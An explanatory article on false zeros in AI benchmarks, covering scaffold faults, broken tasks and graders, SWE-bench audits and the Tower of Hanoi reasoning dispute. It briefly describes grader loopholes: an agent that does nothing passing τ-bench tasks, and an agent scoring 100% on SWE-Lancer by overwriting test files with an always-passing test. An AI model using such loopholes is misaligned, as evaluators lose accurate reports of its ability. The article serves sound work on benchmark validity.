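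Evidence from agents is mixed. On Li and colleagues' tasks, tool problems were the main failure in 97% of GPT-6 Astra's failed runs and 62.5% of the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B's. But Qwen3.5-9B failed far more often, so tool problems were the main failure in about 59% of all its runs, compared with 40% for GPT-6 Astra. Many of these problems may reflect weak recovery from errors, not the tool format.

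Format errors also don't explain some small models' zeros. The small model in the eight-operation workflow usually got the format right but still completed nothing. Time and step limits can affect stronger models more, as they did in Nguyen's runs and in the analytics study, because weaker models often give up or submit a wrong answer before reaching the limits.

### Four changes to the input with no detectable effect

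Finding a fault does not show that it caused the low score. Nguyen tested for causation by comparing the competition's correct setup with four altered versions. Each of the five setups attempted 231 coding tasks four times, for a total of 4,620 jobs. Nguyen committed to the analysis in advance, and a program checked that each job's input contained the intended change and no other.

The correct setup solved 23.8% of its runs. The table shows how each altered version compared.

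| Change | Requests affected | Change in solve rate, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong role on tool results | 89% | −0.3 | −2.8 to +2.2 |
| No summaries when the history grew long | 21% | +0.2 | −2.0 to +2.5 |
| Earlier reasoning removed | 90% | −2.1 | −4.4 to +0.4 |
| Different chat template | 85% | +0.8 | −1.4 to +2.9 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, but small effects remain possible. Adjusted for four comparisons, the intervals still include a drop of 5.1 points from removing the reasoning and a gain of 3.5 points from using the other template. Only 83 of the tasks could show any difference, because the agent solved 13 in every run and the other 135 in none.

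The version without summaries shows that a count of faults can overstate how many successes were lost to them. In 114 of its 924 runs (12.3%), the history grew until the server rejected the request, and the run ended unsolved. This never happened in the correct setup, yet that setup solved 220 runs and the version without summaries solved 222. Most of the 114 runs would therefore probably have failed anyway.

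Removing the earlier reasoning had a clearer effect on time and token use than on success. The average run took 137 seconds instead of 78, and the agent wrote nearly twice as many tokens. The share of runs that ended unsolved at the five-minute limit rose from 1.8% to 11.5%. Under a tighter limit, the same change might have lowered the success rate more.

These results come from one small model, one agent and one kind of task, and they concern only changes to what the model reads. A parser that throws away correct answers is different because every answer it discards is a lost success. Nguyen's experiment still shows that evaluators shouldn't assume a fault matters just because it affects most requests. They need to repair it and measure the score again.

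### When following the format is part of the ability

Whether an unreadable answer is a real failure depends on the purpose of the test. A company that wants an agent to place orders needs valid tool calls because its database accepts nothing else, but a researcher testing whether a model can compare three prices doesn't need JSON.

Kirgis and colleagues apply similar reasoning to token limits. A tight limit distorts a test of an agent's general ability to carry out cyberattacks. If the test is instead meant to measure a particular combination of model, scaffold and budget, the limit is part of what it measures, although the result may not apply to real use.

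Kapoor and colleagues found that agents violated an explicit instruction in their final answer in over 60% of failed tasks on AssistantBench and CORE-Bench. It helps to distinguish instructions that matter to the user, such as giving a price in dollars rather than euros, from those that matter only to the parser, such as putting the price inside particular tags.

How much work a fix takes also matters, as in Lewis's account of obstacles. A company can add a few lines of code to its scaffold to convert complete orders to the required format. But if the model omits the delivery address from some orders and invents a product code in others, no converter can recover the missing information.

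Evaluators can report both a strict score and a lenient one, so that readers can see how much the score depends on format. The lenient parser needs testing on answers that are known to be wrong. For example, if it accepts any reply that contains the correct price, "1240", it will pass an agent that lists all three suppliers' prices and then orders from the wrong one.

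## Impossible tasks and wrong graders

A run can reach the grader intact and still score zero because the task is impossible or the grader rejects correct work. Repairing the scaffold fixes neither fault, so someone has to check the task and its grader.

### Two conditions for a valid benchmark

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) defines two conditions for a sound test of AI agents. Task validity means an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means the grader reports success if and only if the agent solved the task.

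Each condition can fail in two directions, as these possible faults in the pump-buying task show.

| | Score too low | Score too high |
|---|---|---|
| No task validity | One supplier's price list is missing, so nobody can find the cheapest pump | The cheapest supplier always comes first, so an agent can pass without comparing prices |
| No outcome validity | The expected answer contains last year's price, so the grader rejects the right total | The grader accepts any order for a pump, whoever the supplier is |

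Tasks cannot meet a strict definition of task validity, because an agent with the relevant ability may still fail some runs and most tasks require several abilities at once. To interpret a zero, an evaluator needs only a task that an agent with the ability has a fair chance of completing and a grader that accepts every correct result.

Zhu and colleagues turned the two conditions into a checklist and applied it to ten widely used benchmarks. Seven lacked task validity and seven lacked outcome validity. We can learn little about false zeros from these counts, because they include faults that raise scores as well as faults that lower them. Of the six new findings the researchers highlight, five concern scores that were too high and one concerns scores that were too low. Inflated scores may be more common, but they are also easier to demonstrate. An agent that does nothing can expose a lax grader,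 but exposing an impossible task takes a person or agent who could complete it if it weren't broken.

### How capable agents end up with zero

Sometimes an agent can't get what it needs to finish a task. Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that rate limits on websites stopped agents from completing tasks in WebArena, a test of web browsing. Other tasks have no solution, like some of the River Crossing puzzles in the dispute over reasoning models.

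Instructions can also leave out something the grader checks. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical command-line tasks, found this fault in the script-writing tasks mentioned earlier, which were missing a file path. Instructions can even contradict the grader. According to Anthropic, METR found tasks in its benchmark that told agents to reach a stated score, although the grader required them to exceed it. Models that followed the instructions did worse than models that ignored the target.

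A question may have more than one good answer. BIRD tests whether agents can turn questions into database queries, and its grader compares the output of the agent's query with that of a reference query. One question asks for details of the country with the smallest population. If two countries tie, one reasonable query returns both and another returns only one. The grader accepts only the query whose output matches the reference output.

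It can be hard to say whether an unexpected answer is right. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, after finding a loophole in the booking policy. Anthropic considers the result better for the customer than the expected answer, but an airline might prefer the expected answer.

The reference may also be wrong. In a sample report on BIRD, Zhu and colleagues put the share of incorrect reference queries at 11.65% and show how to adjust for it. If e is the share of wrong references and s is the recorded success rate, their estimate of the true success rate is

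e + (1 − 2e)s

This formula treats every answer that disagrees with a wrong reference as correct. At a score of zero it gives 11.65%, even for an agent that never writes a query, so it doesn't work at the floor. The error rate is still an upper limit if the grader correctly judges every question with a correct reference. In that case, an agent that scores zero has a true success rate of at most 11.65%.

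Tasks that once worked can break later. OSWorld tests agents on ordinary computer software, and some of its tasks use live websites in the Chrome browser. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks no longer worked because the sites had changed their layout, addresses or functions. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, a plain-language summary of the study, describes one of these tasks, in which the grader marked correct actions as wrong because it looked for a page element labelled "search-date" that the website had removed. Human experts had confirmed that the OSWorld tasks were solvable when they built the benchmark, but such a check can become outdated if a task depends on a live site.

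The researchers report that these changes lowered the best open-source agent's score by 28 percentage points. Thirteen of 46 is 28.3%, so the agent would gain that much only if it passed all 13 tasks after repair. It is safer to read the figure as the most the agent could have lost.

A faulty task can hide success only on that task, so such faults can explain a zero on a whole benchmark only if they affect every task. This is unlikely unless the tasks share a template or grader. When a model fails every task, the cause is more often a problem that affects all its runs, such as an unreadable output format or a lack of ability.

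### Audits of two coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, contains 500 real problems from public Python projects. The agent receives a description of the problem and the code as it was before the fix, and must write a patch, a set of changes to the code. The grader then runs tests that the agent never sees, taken from the project's own fix. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the patch is applied. Others check that the patch hasn't broken anything else.

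OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 by selecting problems from an earlier collection. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI dropped those with unclear descriptions or unfair tests. Many faults survived, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes. For this audit, the company took the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems:

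| Fault | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| Tests accept only a particular way of writing the fix | 35.5% |
| Tests check features that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

In one problem, an agent had to make a diagram tool show the data types written in a program's code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears in the project's own fix but not in the description. A patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails with an import error before any test runs. In another problem, the project had fixed three bugs at once. The tests cover all three, but the description mentions only one, so models often fix that one and fail.

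The 59.4% amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the full benchmark. Because o3 solved some of the 138 problems in part of its runs, the figure isn't the chance that a problem with a zero score is faulty. The audit also left out the problems that o3 solved reliably, so it doesn't measure how much more common faults are among the failures.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the parameter and the software version that introduced it. It had apparently learned this in training from public material about the project. One model's success on a problem therefore doesn't prove that another model had a fair chance of solving it.

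OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but then found similar faults there. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and the company has withdrawn its recommendation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* traces the faults to the use of real software projects, which produced tasks that were too strict, too vague or misleading. The benchmark's public set has 731 tasks, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, so 30% of that set would be about 220 tasks.

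An independent audit found a lower figure. In *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one user reports checking the whole set and finding 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. Some of these tasks had tests that required the exact class names from the original fix. The two estimates may be compatible, since a task can have a serious fault and still be solvable.

### When a zero suggests a broken task

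Anthropic's rule of thumb is that if a frontier model fails a task in all of a hundred runs, the task is usually broken. This rule can mislead when applied to a small model, even on the same benchmark.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 tasks, of which 50 are impossible, and each model attempts every task 100 times. A frontier model might fail all 100 attempts on 2% of the 950 solvable tasks, while a small model might fail all 100 on 60%. If the benchmark were far too hard for current models, even a frontier model might fail every attempt on 90% of the solvable tasks.

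| | Impossible tasks with 0 of 100 | Sound tasks with 0 of 100 | Share of zeros from impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | 50 | 19 | 72% |
| Small model | 50 | 570 | 8% |
| Frontier model, much harder benchmark | 50 | 855 | 6% |

These numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. The more often a model fails sound tasks, the weaker a failure is as evidence that a task is flawed.

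Some benchmarks are very hard on purpose. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, suggest that frontier models should start at 0.1% to 10% accuracy on a new benchmark, to leave room to measure progress. They also report advice from Ofir Press, a creator of SWE-bench, to write questions so hard that all of today's models fail. Zeros are expected on such a benchmark, and Anthropic's rule gives little reason to suspect the tasks.

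A small model can score zero on many tasks that have a known solution, as Gemma 4 E4B did on the 83 coding tasks it never solved. Nguyen compared it with the larger Gemma 4 model on a separate set of 26 tasks. The larger model solved 11 tasks at least once, and the small one solved five of those 11 and no others. The small model's zeros on the other six can't be due to impossible tasks, but they may not be entirely due to the model either, since the two models ran with different agent software and hardware.

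Another model's success is strong evidence that a task is possible if both models used the same protocol and someone has checked that the success was genuine. But the grader may still be wrong. If the tests accept only one function name, a model that happens to choose that name will pass, while a model with an equally good patch may fail in every run.

### Checking a task before testing a model

The simplest checks are to grade a known correct solution, which must pass, and an empty one, which must fail. Nguyen did this for 580 coding tasks. The correct patch passed on all of them, but the empty patch also passed on one, so Nguyen removed that task. Nguyen later moved the tests into isolated containers and repeated both checks on the 481 tasks chosen for the experiments. This time, every correct patch passed and every empty patch failed.

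A task can pass both checks and still be unfair. Every task in SWE-bench Verified should pass them, because the tests come from the same project as the correct patch. The `get_annotation` task passes because the project's own patch contains a function with the right name. In 2025, Zhu and colleagues gave SWE-bench Verified a full score for task validity, partly because every task came with a working patch. OpenAI's reviewers found the missing requirements only when they compared the descriptions with the tests.

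The checks also don't cover the agent's working environment. Nguyen points out that they would not reveal that the agent's command line used a different version of Python. In the pump example, an administrator could enter the right order and see the grader accept it, even though the agent's own account can't write to the database. A short script that places the order using the agent's account and tools would expose the problem. Zhu and colleagues recommend an automatic solver for every benchmark, and four of the ten they assessed had none.

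The easiest way to find missing requirements is to give the task to someone who doesn't know the answer. Anthropic suggests that two experts should independently agree on whether a result passes, and should be able to pass the task themselves. To test for a false zero, the experts should see only what the agent sees. If an expert writes a correct patch and it fails, the tests are too strict.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
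|---|---|---|
| Grade a reference solution | Tests that reject even the intended solution | A wrong reference answer, or tests that accept nothing else |
| Grade an empty solution | Credit for doing nothing | Credit for wrong work |
| Carry out the reference solution with the agent's tools | Missing files or permissions | Requirements missing from the instructions |
| Give an expert the agent's instructions | Missing requirements and overly strict tests | Faults in the model's input, such as a wrong chat template |

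Expert attempts are expensive, so evaluators may have to choose which tasks to check this way. Zhu and colleagues suggest looking for odd patterns in early trials. If agents keep failing tasks that seem easy, those tasks may be impossible. If they succeed only on tasks that seem hard, those tasks may have a shortcut.

Graders that rely on judgement need a further check. Evaluators often measure how well two graders agree, but the raw percentage of agreement is almost useless when scores are near the floor. If two graders each pass 2 of 100 runs but never the same one, they agree on 96 runs. Two graders who each passed 2% of runs at random would also agree about 96% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is about −0.02 here, so the graders agree no more than they would by chance.

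Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 gave no measure of agreement that corrects for chance. Caban chose the papers to cover particular kinds of failure, so the proportion may differ in the field as a whole. Even kappa is undefined when both graders reject every run, so an evaluator has to give the graders some correct solutions to find out whether they would recognise a success.

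### An agent that passes by doing nothing

A score above zero doesn't prove ability either. In τ-bench, the benchmark in which Kirgis and colleagues found 25 faulty airline tasks, some customers ask for something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the ticket, find the rule and refuse. But the grader checks only that the database hasn't changed and that the agent's replies contain any required text. Many of these tasks require no text, so an agent that does nothing can pass them.

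Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returns nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o passed 35% of the airline tasks. A third agent, which printed the whole database, passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks. It gained its extra passes over the agent that returns nothing on tasks where the grader checked whether the reply contained a piece of text.

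Repeating the tasks doesn't expose such an agent, because it passes the same ones every time. Its pass^5 is therefore also 38%, well above the 20.8% average for Kirgis and colleagues' 13 models on the full set of tasks.

Other benchmarks have had larger loopholes. SWE-Lancer consists of paid freelance programming jobs. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent could score 100% without doing any of them by overwriting the test files with a test that always passes.

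Running an agent that does nothing is an easy way to find a test's floor. Yet of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed, only GAIA included results for a comparable baseline, a plain search engine. On τ-bench's airline tasks, the floor is well above zero. A model that scores 35% may have handled some difficult requests, or it may have done little more than leave the database unchanged. Separately scoring the tasks that require a database change would help distinguish these cases, because an agent that does nothing fails all of those tasks.

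## The Tower of Hanoi dispute over reasoning models

In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported that leading reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, scored close to zero on simple puzzles once the puzzles were big enough. The Guardian and the Wall Street Journal covered the finding. By 10 June, a published comment had blamed the tests instead. Later experiments have settled part of the dispute, showing that each side was right about some of the zeros.

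### Four puzzles of adjustable size

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used puzzles whose rules stay the same while their size changes. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of disks on the first, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This requires moving all the smaller disks to the spare peg, moving the largest disk, then moving the smaller ones again to put them back on top. Each extra disk therefore doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, so n disks take at least 2^n − 1 moves.

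The other three puzzles were:

- **Checker Jumping:** swap n red and n blue checkers in a row with one empty space, by sliding forward or jumping over a checker of the other colour. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- **River Crossing:** take n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- **Blocks World:** rearrange stacks of lettered blocks by moving one top block at a time.

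The model had to write out every move, and a simulator checked the list. One illegal move made the whole answer wrong, but the solution did not have to be the shortest. The main comparisons were between Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning, and between DeepSeek-R1 and its standard counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. The team also tested OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller version of R1. It collected 25 answers per model at each puzzle size and allowed Claude and the DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens.

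On the smallest puzzles, the standard models did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and on large ones both kinds scored zero or nearly zero. For the Tower of Hanoi, scores fell this low at around eight or nine disks.

Shojaee and colleagues thought two further results pointed to a basic limit. The reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles grew, but began to write less near the size where accuracy reached zero, although they were mostly well below the token limit. When the prompt included a solution method for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, accuracy still fell to zero at about the same sizes.

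### Whether the answer fits

In a published comment, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) argued that the models reached their output limit, and estimated that each move takes about 10 tokens. Lawsen credits Claude Opus with most of the writing.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for one full list | Share of a 64,000-token limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% |
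| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 512% |

The comment's first version assumed that models write out the whole list of moves again at each step of their reasoning, so the tokens needed would grow with the square of the number of moves. That put the limit at six or seven disks, close to where the scores fell. Readers pointed out that models don't do this on large puzzles. The corrected version puts the limit at 12 or 13 disks, and Lawsen acknowledges that most models failed well before that.

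The token limit therefore doesn't explain the zeros at eight to ten disks. A model could write out the eight-disk solution 25 times within 64,000 tokens. Above 12 disks the objection is correct, and Shojaee and colleagues have removed those sizes from their study. Even 12 disks may be too many, because they prompt the model to write the complete list of moves in both its reasoning and its answer, which would take about 82,000 tokens.

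Lawsen then suggested that models choose to stop early. In a replication posted on Twitter, a model ended its list of moves with "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Such early stopping does happen, but neither paper reports how often. It also doesn't fit the typical failure in the Apple study. A list shortened this way would contain only legal moves, whereas Shojaee and colleagues usually found a wrong move, at around move 40 or 50 of the 255 needed for eight disks.

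Two other experiments also found failures when models had enough room to answer. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek models wrote whole Tower of Hanoi solutions in a single response, and none of their answers was cut off. In *BeyondBench* (2025), a small model, Qwen3-4B, made 22 correct moves on a seven-disk puzzle, then illegally put disk 5 on top of the smaller disk 3. It continued for another 40 moves, and at move 63 its output declared the puzzle finished. A seven-disk puzzle takes at least 127 moves, so the model was failing to track the disks long before length became a problem.

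### River Crossing puzzles with no solution

The comment identified a clear mistake in the River Crossing test. The Apple team had included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three people, which have no solution. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) explain in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* that a boat for four or more people can take any number of pairs across, but a smaller boat for k people works only for up to 2k − 1 pairs. The limit is therefore three pairs with a boat for two and five pairs with a boat for three. Every answer to these unsolvable puzzles had to score zero, even a correct statement that no solution exists.

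Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped the puzzles with six or more pairs, which can't be solved. They say they did so because the puzzle's structure changes at that size. But they also point out that most of their models already failed with three pairs, which can be solved in only 11 moves.

Those failures are still valid results. In one example from the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got even the two-pair puzzle wrong, leaving an actor with the other actor's agent. The prompt had included a correct five-move solution to that same puzzle, as a sample of the answer format. The puzzle is therefore solvable and its solution is short, so length and impossibility can't explain the error.

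However, other reasoning models could do better. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro only on solvable puzzles, using slightly modified Apple prompts and ten runs per size. It had little trouble with a two-person boat, for which only puzzles with two or three pairs are solvable. It did worst with five pairs and a three-person boat, but reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-person boat.

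The 100-pair puzzle has a simple solution despite its size. Two pairs cross together, one pair brings the boat back, and repeating this takes everyone across in 197 trips. Every actor is always with their own agent, so the rule about rival agents is never broken. Gemini's success shows that it could follow a simple pattern for nearly 200 moves without a mistake. The five-pair puzzle is a better test of planning, and Gemini often failed it.

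The comment also objected to the Blocks World puzzle, where the prompt asked for the shortest solution although the grader accepted any valid one. Finding the shortest solution can be far harder than finding a valid one, so a model that followed the instruction did more work than the grader required. The prompt printed in the revised study no longer asks for the shortest solution. Nobody has compared the two versions, so it is unknown how much the original wording lowered scores.

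### Other ways of asking for the solution

Critics tried to separate knowing how to solve the Tower of Hanoi from writing out the moves. Their tests, and the Apple team's own test in which the model was given a method, require the model to do different things.

| What the model receives and must write | Must find or recall a method | Must keep track of the disks | One wrong move ruins the result |
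|---|---|---|---|
| The rules; the full list of moves | Yes | Throughout | Yes |
| The rules and a method; the full list | No | Throughout | Yes |
| The rules; a program that prints the list | Yes | No | No, the computer makes the moves |
| The current position; the next few moves | Yes | Within each request | Yes |
| The current position and a method; one move, with voting | No | For one move | No, voting can correct it |

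Lawsen asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks. Lawsen reports very high accuracy, with answers under 5,000 tokens, but gives no counts and acknowledges running few trials. The result suggests that the models know the method, but it can't show that they could carry it out. The program is also a standard exercise that they have probably seen many times in training.

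Shojaee and colleagues defend their rejection of tools and programs by comparing a model that uses them to a student who wants software to do the integrals in a maths exam meant to test understanding of integration. That is a fair defence of their protocol, but the restriction also means that their zero scores don't measure what the same models could do for someone who only needs the puzzle solved, since that person would run a program the model wrote.

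Asking for a few moves at a time stays closer to the original test. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the current position, asked for the next few moves, and continued from the position it reached. They ran ten trials at each size from 3 to 10 disks. Although no single answer was long, the model still failed consistently from about eight disks. They conclude that output length does not fully explain the failures and that the models' own limits also contribute.

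The same experiment casts some doubt on the idea that models write less because they predict a long answer. Gemini used fewer tokens per request on the largest puzzles, even though each request was for only a few moves. The researchers suspect that the model detects when a puzzle is too hard for it to solve, but they have no direct evidence for this.

They also had two copies of the model take turns. The pair did worse and began to have trouble at four disks. Their moves were mostly legal but looped without getting closer to the goal. A model that is only careless about the rules would make illegal moves, so the loops look more like a failure to plan. The loops may also come from the set-up, because each copy had to work out the current position from the other's latest moves.

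### Small errors or a failure to reason

Even if the answer fits within the output limit and the puzzle is solvable, the zeros could come from small errors that add up over many moves. A 10-disk solution takes about 10,000 tokens. A model that gets each token right 99.99% of the time would complete the solution in about 37% of runs.

Shojaee and colleagues point out that with 10 disks the first error typically comes within about 100 moves, a tenth of the way through. This is good evidence that the models didn't fail for lack of space, but accumulating errors would produce the same pattern. A model with a 1% error rate per move makes its first mistake after about 100 moves on average, however long the puzzle is.

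They also tested whether random token sampling caused the errors. With normal sampling, DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles, and its success rate first fell to zero at nine disks. At temperature zero, it solved no eight-disk puzzles. They conclude that sampling is not the main cause. But repeated runs at temperature zero provide little more evidence than one run, and a model with an 18% success rate fails a single run 82% of the time. Mistakes can also occur without randomness, because the most probable token can be wrong.

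*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested the effect of length more directly. The researchers asked models for only the first part of a 10-disk solution and varied the number of moves required. They also numbered the disks in random order so a memorised solution would not help. Accuracy fell steeply as the number of moves rose, although the puzzle always had 10 disks. A formula for accumulating random errors fitted the results, and the researchers concluded that reasoning had not failed.

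But a constant error rate can't explain all of the Apple results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved five-disk puzzles, which take 31 moves, almost every time. If that means 95% of runs, the same error rate per move would give it a 66% success rate with eight disks. Its actual rate was close to zero, so it must have made more errors per move on the larger puzzle. One possible reason is that a short solution leaves the model plenty of room to check its work. Another is that more disks are harder to track.

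Supplying a solution method in the prompt is less informative than it seems. The models very likely already knew the Tower of Hanoi method, so repeating it could hardly help. Their results on that puzzle do suggest that they had trouble carrying out the method rather than finding it, which agrees with Sinha and colleagues' running-total experiments. The Checker Jumping results can't support the same conclusion. The method supplied for that puzzle was to try every legal move, continue from there and go back when stuck, so a model following it still has to do the whole search.

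Part of the remaining disagreement is about what "reasoning" means. The Apple team counts the ability to carry out logical steps as part of it, while Lawsen wants to distinguish "reasoning from typing". Both can accept that the models had a correct method for solving the Tower of Hanoi but could not reliably write out 255 correct moves.

### A million moves without an error

In November 2025, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves (*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*). They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model without extended reasoning, and prompted it for one move at a time. Each prompt contained a general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model had to return the next move and the resulting position.

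The software sent each request at least three times and accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead of every other. Suppose a single answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers agree with each other, which is the worst case. The right answer then wins by k votes with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

With an error rate of one in a thousand and k = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves, so the chance of solving the whole puzzle is about 99.9%. Without voting, the model would make about a thousand mistakes.

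Voting works only if the model doesn't keep making the same mistake on the same move. In two runs on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, the model got no move wrong both times, but in the full puzzle a few moves were much harder than the rest, and one took 18 rounds of voting. To reduce repeated mistakes, the software threw away answers that were too long or in the wrong format. When the team instead used a parser that repaired format errors, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves. Badly formatted answers were often wrong too, so a lenient parser would have made the voting less reliable here.

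The result doesn't refute the Apple study, because the experiment tested a different ability. The prompt supplied the strategy, and the software kept the record and corrected errors, so the model never had to plan or remember anything beyond one move. Meyerson and colleagues say they tested whether the model could execute a strategy, not whether it could find one.

In one experiment, the error rate per move stayed about the same as the number of disks grew. This rules out one explanation of the zeros, that single moves in a large puzzle are too hard for language models. In the Apple study the error rate per move seems to have risen, so the difficulty probably comes from producing the moves in one long answer and keeping track of the disks along the way.

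Even without voting, a model that makes one move at a time with an error rate of one in a thousand would complete the 255 moves for eight disks in about 77% of runs, which is better than the other results at this size. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed consistently at eight disks, although it too received the current position with each request. Its prompts gave the rules but apparently no strategy, so it had to work out what to do next from the middle of the puzzle, which may have been harder than continuing a solution from the start. Giving Gemini the strategy would show whether this was the obstacle.

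### Newer models

In April 2026, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues repeated this kind of test in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, using nine puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, River Crossing and Checker Jumping. They tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the original study also used. They report that accuracy was high on small puzzles but fell sharply beyond a certain size, often by more than 50%. Longer reasoning did not reliably help.

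Newer models still get worse as the puzzles grow, but their accuracy does not necessarily fall to zero. Utsho and colleagues define the point of "reasoning collapse" as the puzzle size at which accuracy falls fastest. Any model whose accuracy declines has such a point, even if it still solves half the puzzles at that size.

Another argument in the dispute is that a model that really reasons should get worse gradually, so an abrupt fall suggests pattern matching. Tower of Hanoi results can't support that inference, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A model with a constant 99.5% accuracy per move would solve the puzzle 86% of the time with 5 disks, 28% with 8 and 0.6% with 10. On a graph this looks like a collapse, although the model's reasoning hasn't changed.

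One of their graders also has a fault. The rules of Checker Jumping allow a jump only over a checker of the other colour, but the published checking procedure accepts a jump over any checker. This could make some scores too high, but it can't cause a zero.

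## Measuring progress when no task is completed

In the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, a model that makes its first mistake at move 100 gets the same zero as one that makes it at move 2. To tell them apart, an evaluator needs a measure that still varies when no run succeeds. Five such measures are common.

| Measure | What the evaluator computes | Access needed | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps completed | Number or share of required steps done correctly | A log of the agent's actions | Rewards steps that any agent would take |
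| Checkpoints reached | Share of runs that reach a given intermediate state | A log, or snapshots of the environment | Misses agents that take another route |
| Distance from the correct final state | Number of differences, or of actions still needed | The final state and a correct one to compare it with | Can favour an agent that does nothing |
| Probability of the correct answer | Probability the model assigns to a reference answer | Token probabilities | Holds only for one wording and one prompt |
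| Score on easier versions | Success rate on shorter or simpler tasks | Tasks of graded difficulty | Easier versions may need a different ability |

### Partial credit

Suppose the evaluator of the pump task awards one point for opening each of the three price lists, one for the right order and one for the right total. An agent that opens every list and then picks the wrong supplier scores 3 out of 5. Almost any agent that can open a file could score as high, so that score doesn't show that an agent can compare prices. Scoring a simple baseline reveals this floor, as the comparison with random guessing did for the eight-operation workflow.

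A good checkpoint is a step that every successful run must pass and a baseline seldom reaches. Opening a price list may not qualify, since a baseline may often do it and a successful agent could instead fetch all three prices with a single database search. Good checkpoints also show how many runs got far enough to need a particular ability.

Distance from the correct final state can misrepresent progress. After 127 of the 255 moves in the shortest eight-disk Tower of Hanoi solution, the seven smaller disks are on the spare peg and the largest has not moved. A measure that counts disks on the target peg scores this position zero, the same as the start. If the seven disks are on the target peg instead, the score is 7 out of 8, but the player has to take them all off again and still needs 255 moves. Counting the moves still needed avoids this problem, but the evaluator needs a program that can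 solve the puzzle from any position.

When progress is measured by counting errors in the final database, an agent that does nothing can appear to have made the best attempt. If the pump agent leaves the order table empty, the only error is one missing row. If it compares the prices but makes a slip and orders from the wrong supplier, the correct row is still missing and the table also contains a wrong one.

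Easier versions of a task show where a model stops succeeding, but extending the results to the full task is risky. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success with five disks, for example, did not predict its near-zero score with eight. A short version may also be easy for a reason that does not apply to the full task, such as the model having memorized the three-disk solution in training.

### The probability of the correct answer

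A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in the correct answer gives the chance that the model writes exactly that answer when it samples from these probabilities. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, an evaluator would need about 300,000 runs to be 95% sure of seeing the answer at least once, but can calculate the chance from the probabilities of that one answer's tokens.

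Many evaluators can't get these numbers. Some developers' APIs do not provide them, as Takayama and Shimizu (2026) point out in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*. Models that reason before answering pose a further problem, because the probability of the final answer depends on the reasoning. The probability of an immediate answer is easier to compute, but it may be very different from the model's success rate when it reasons first.

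For multiple-choice questions, evaluators usually rescale the options' probabilities to add up to 100%. This can hide a model's failure to answer in the required format. Suppose a model gives the correct letter a probability of 0.1% and each of the three wrong letters 0.05%, because it is almost certain to begin with ordinary prose. After rescaling, the correct letter has 40%. That may be a fair sign of the model's knowledge, but the model would almost never succeed on a test that requires a single letter.

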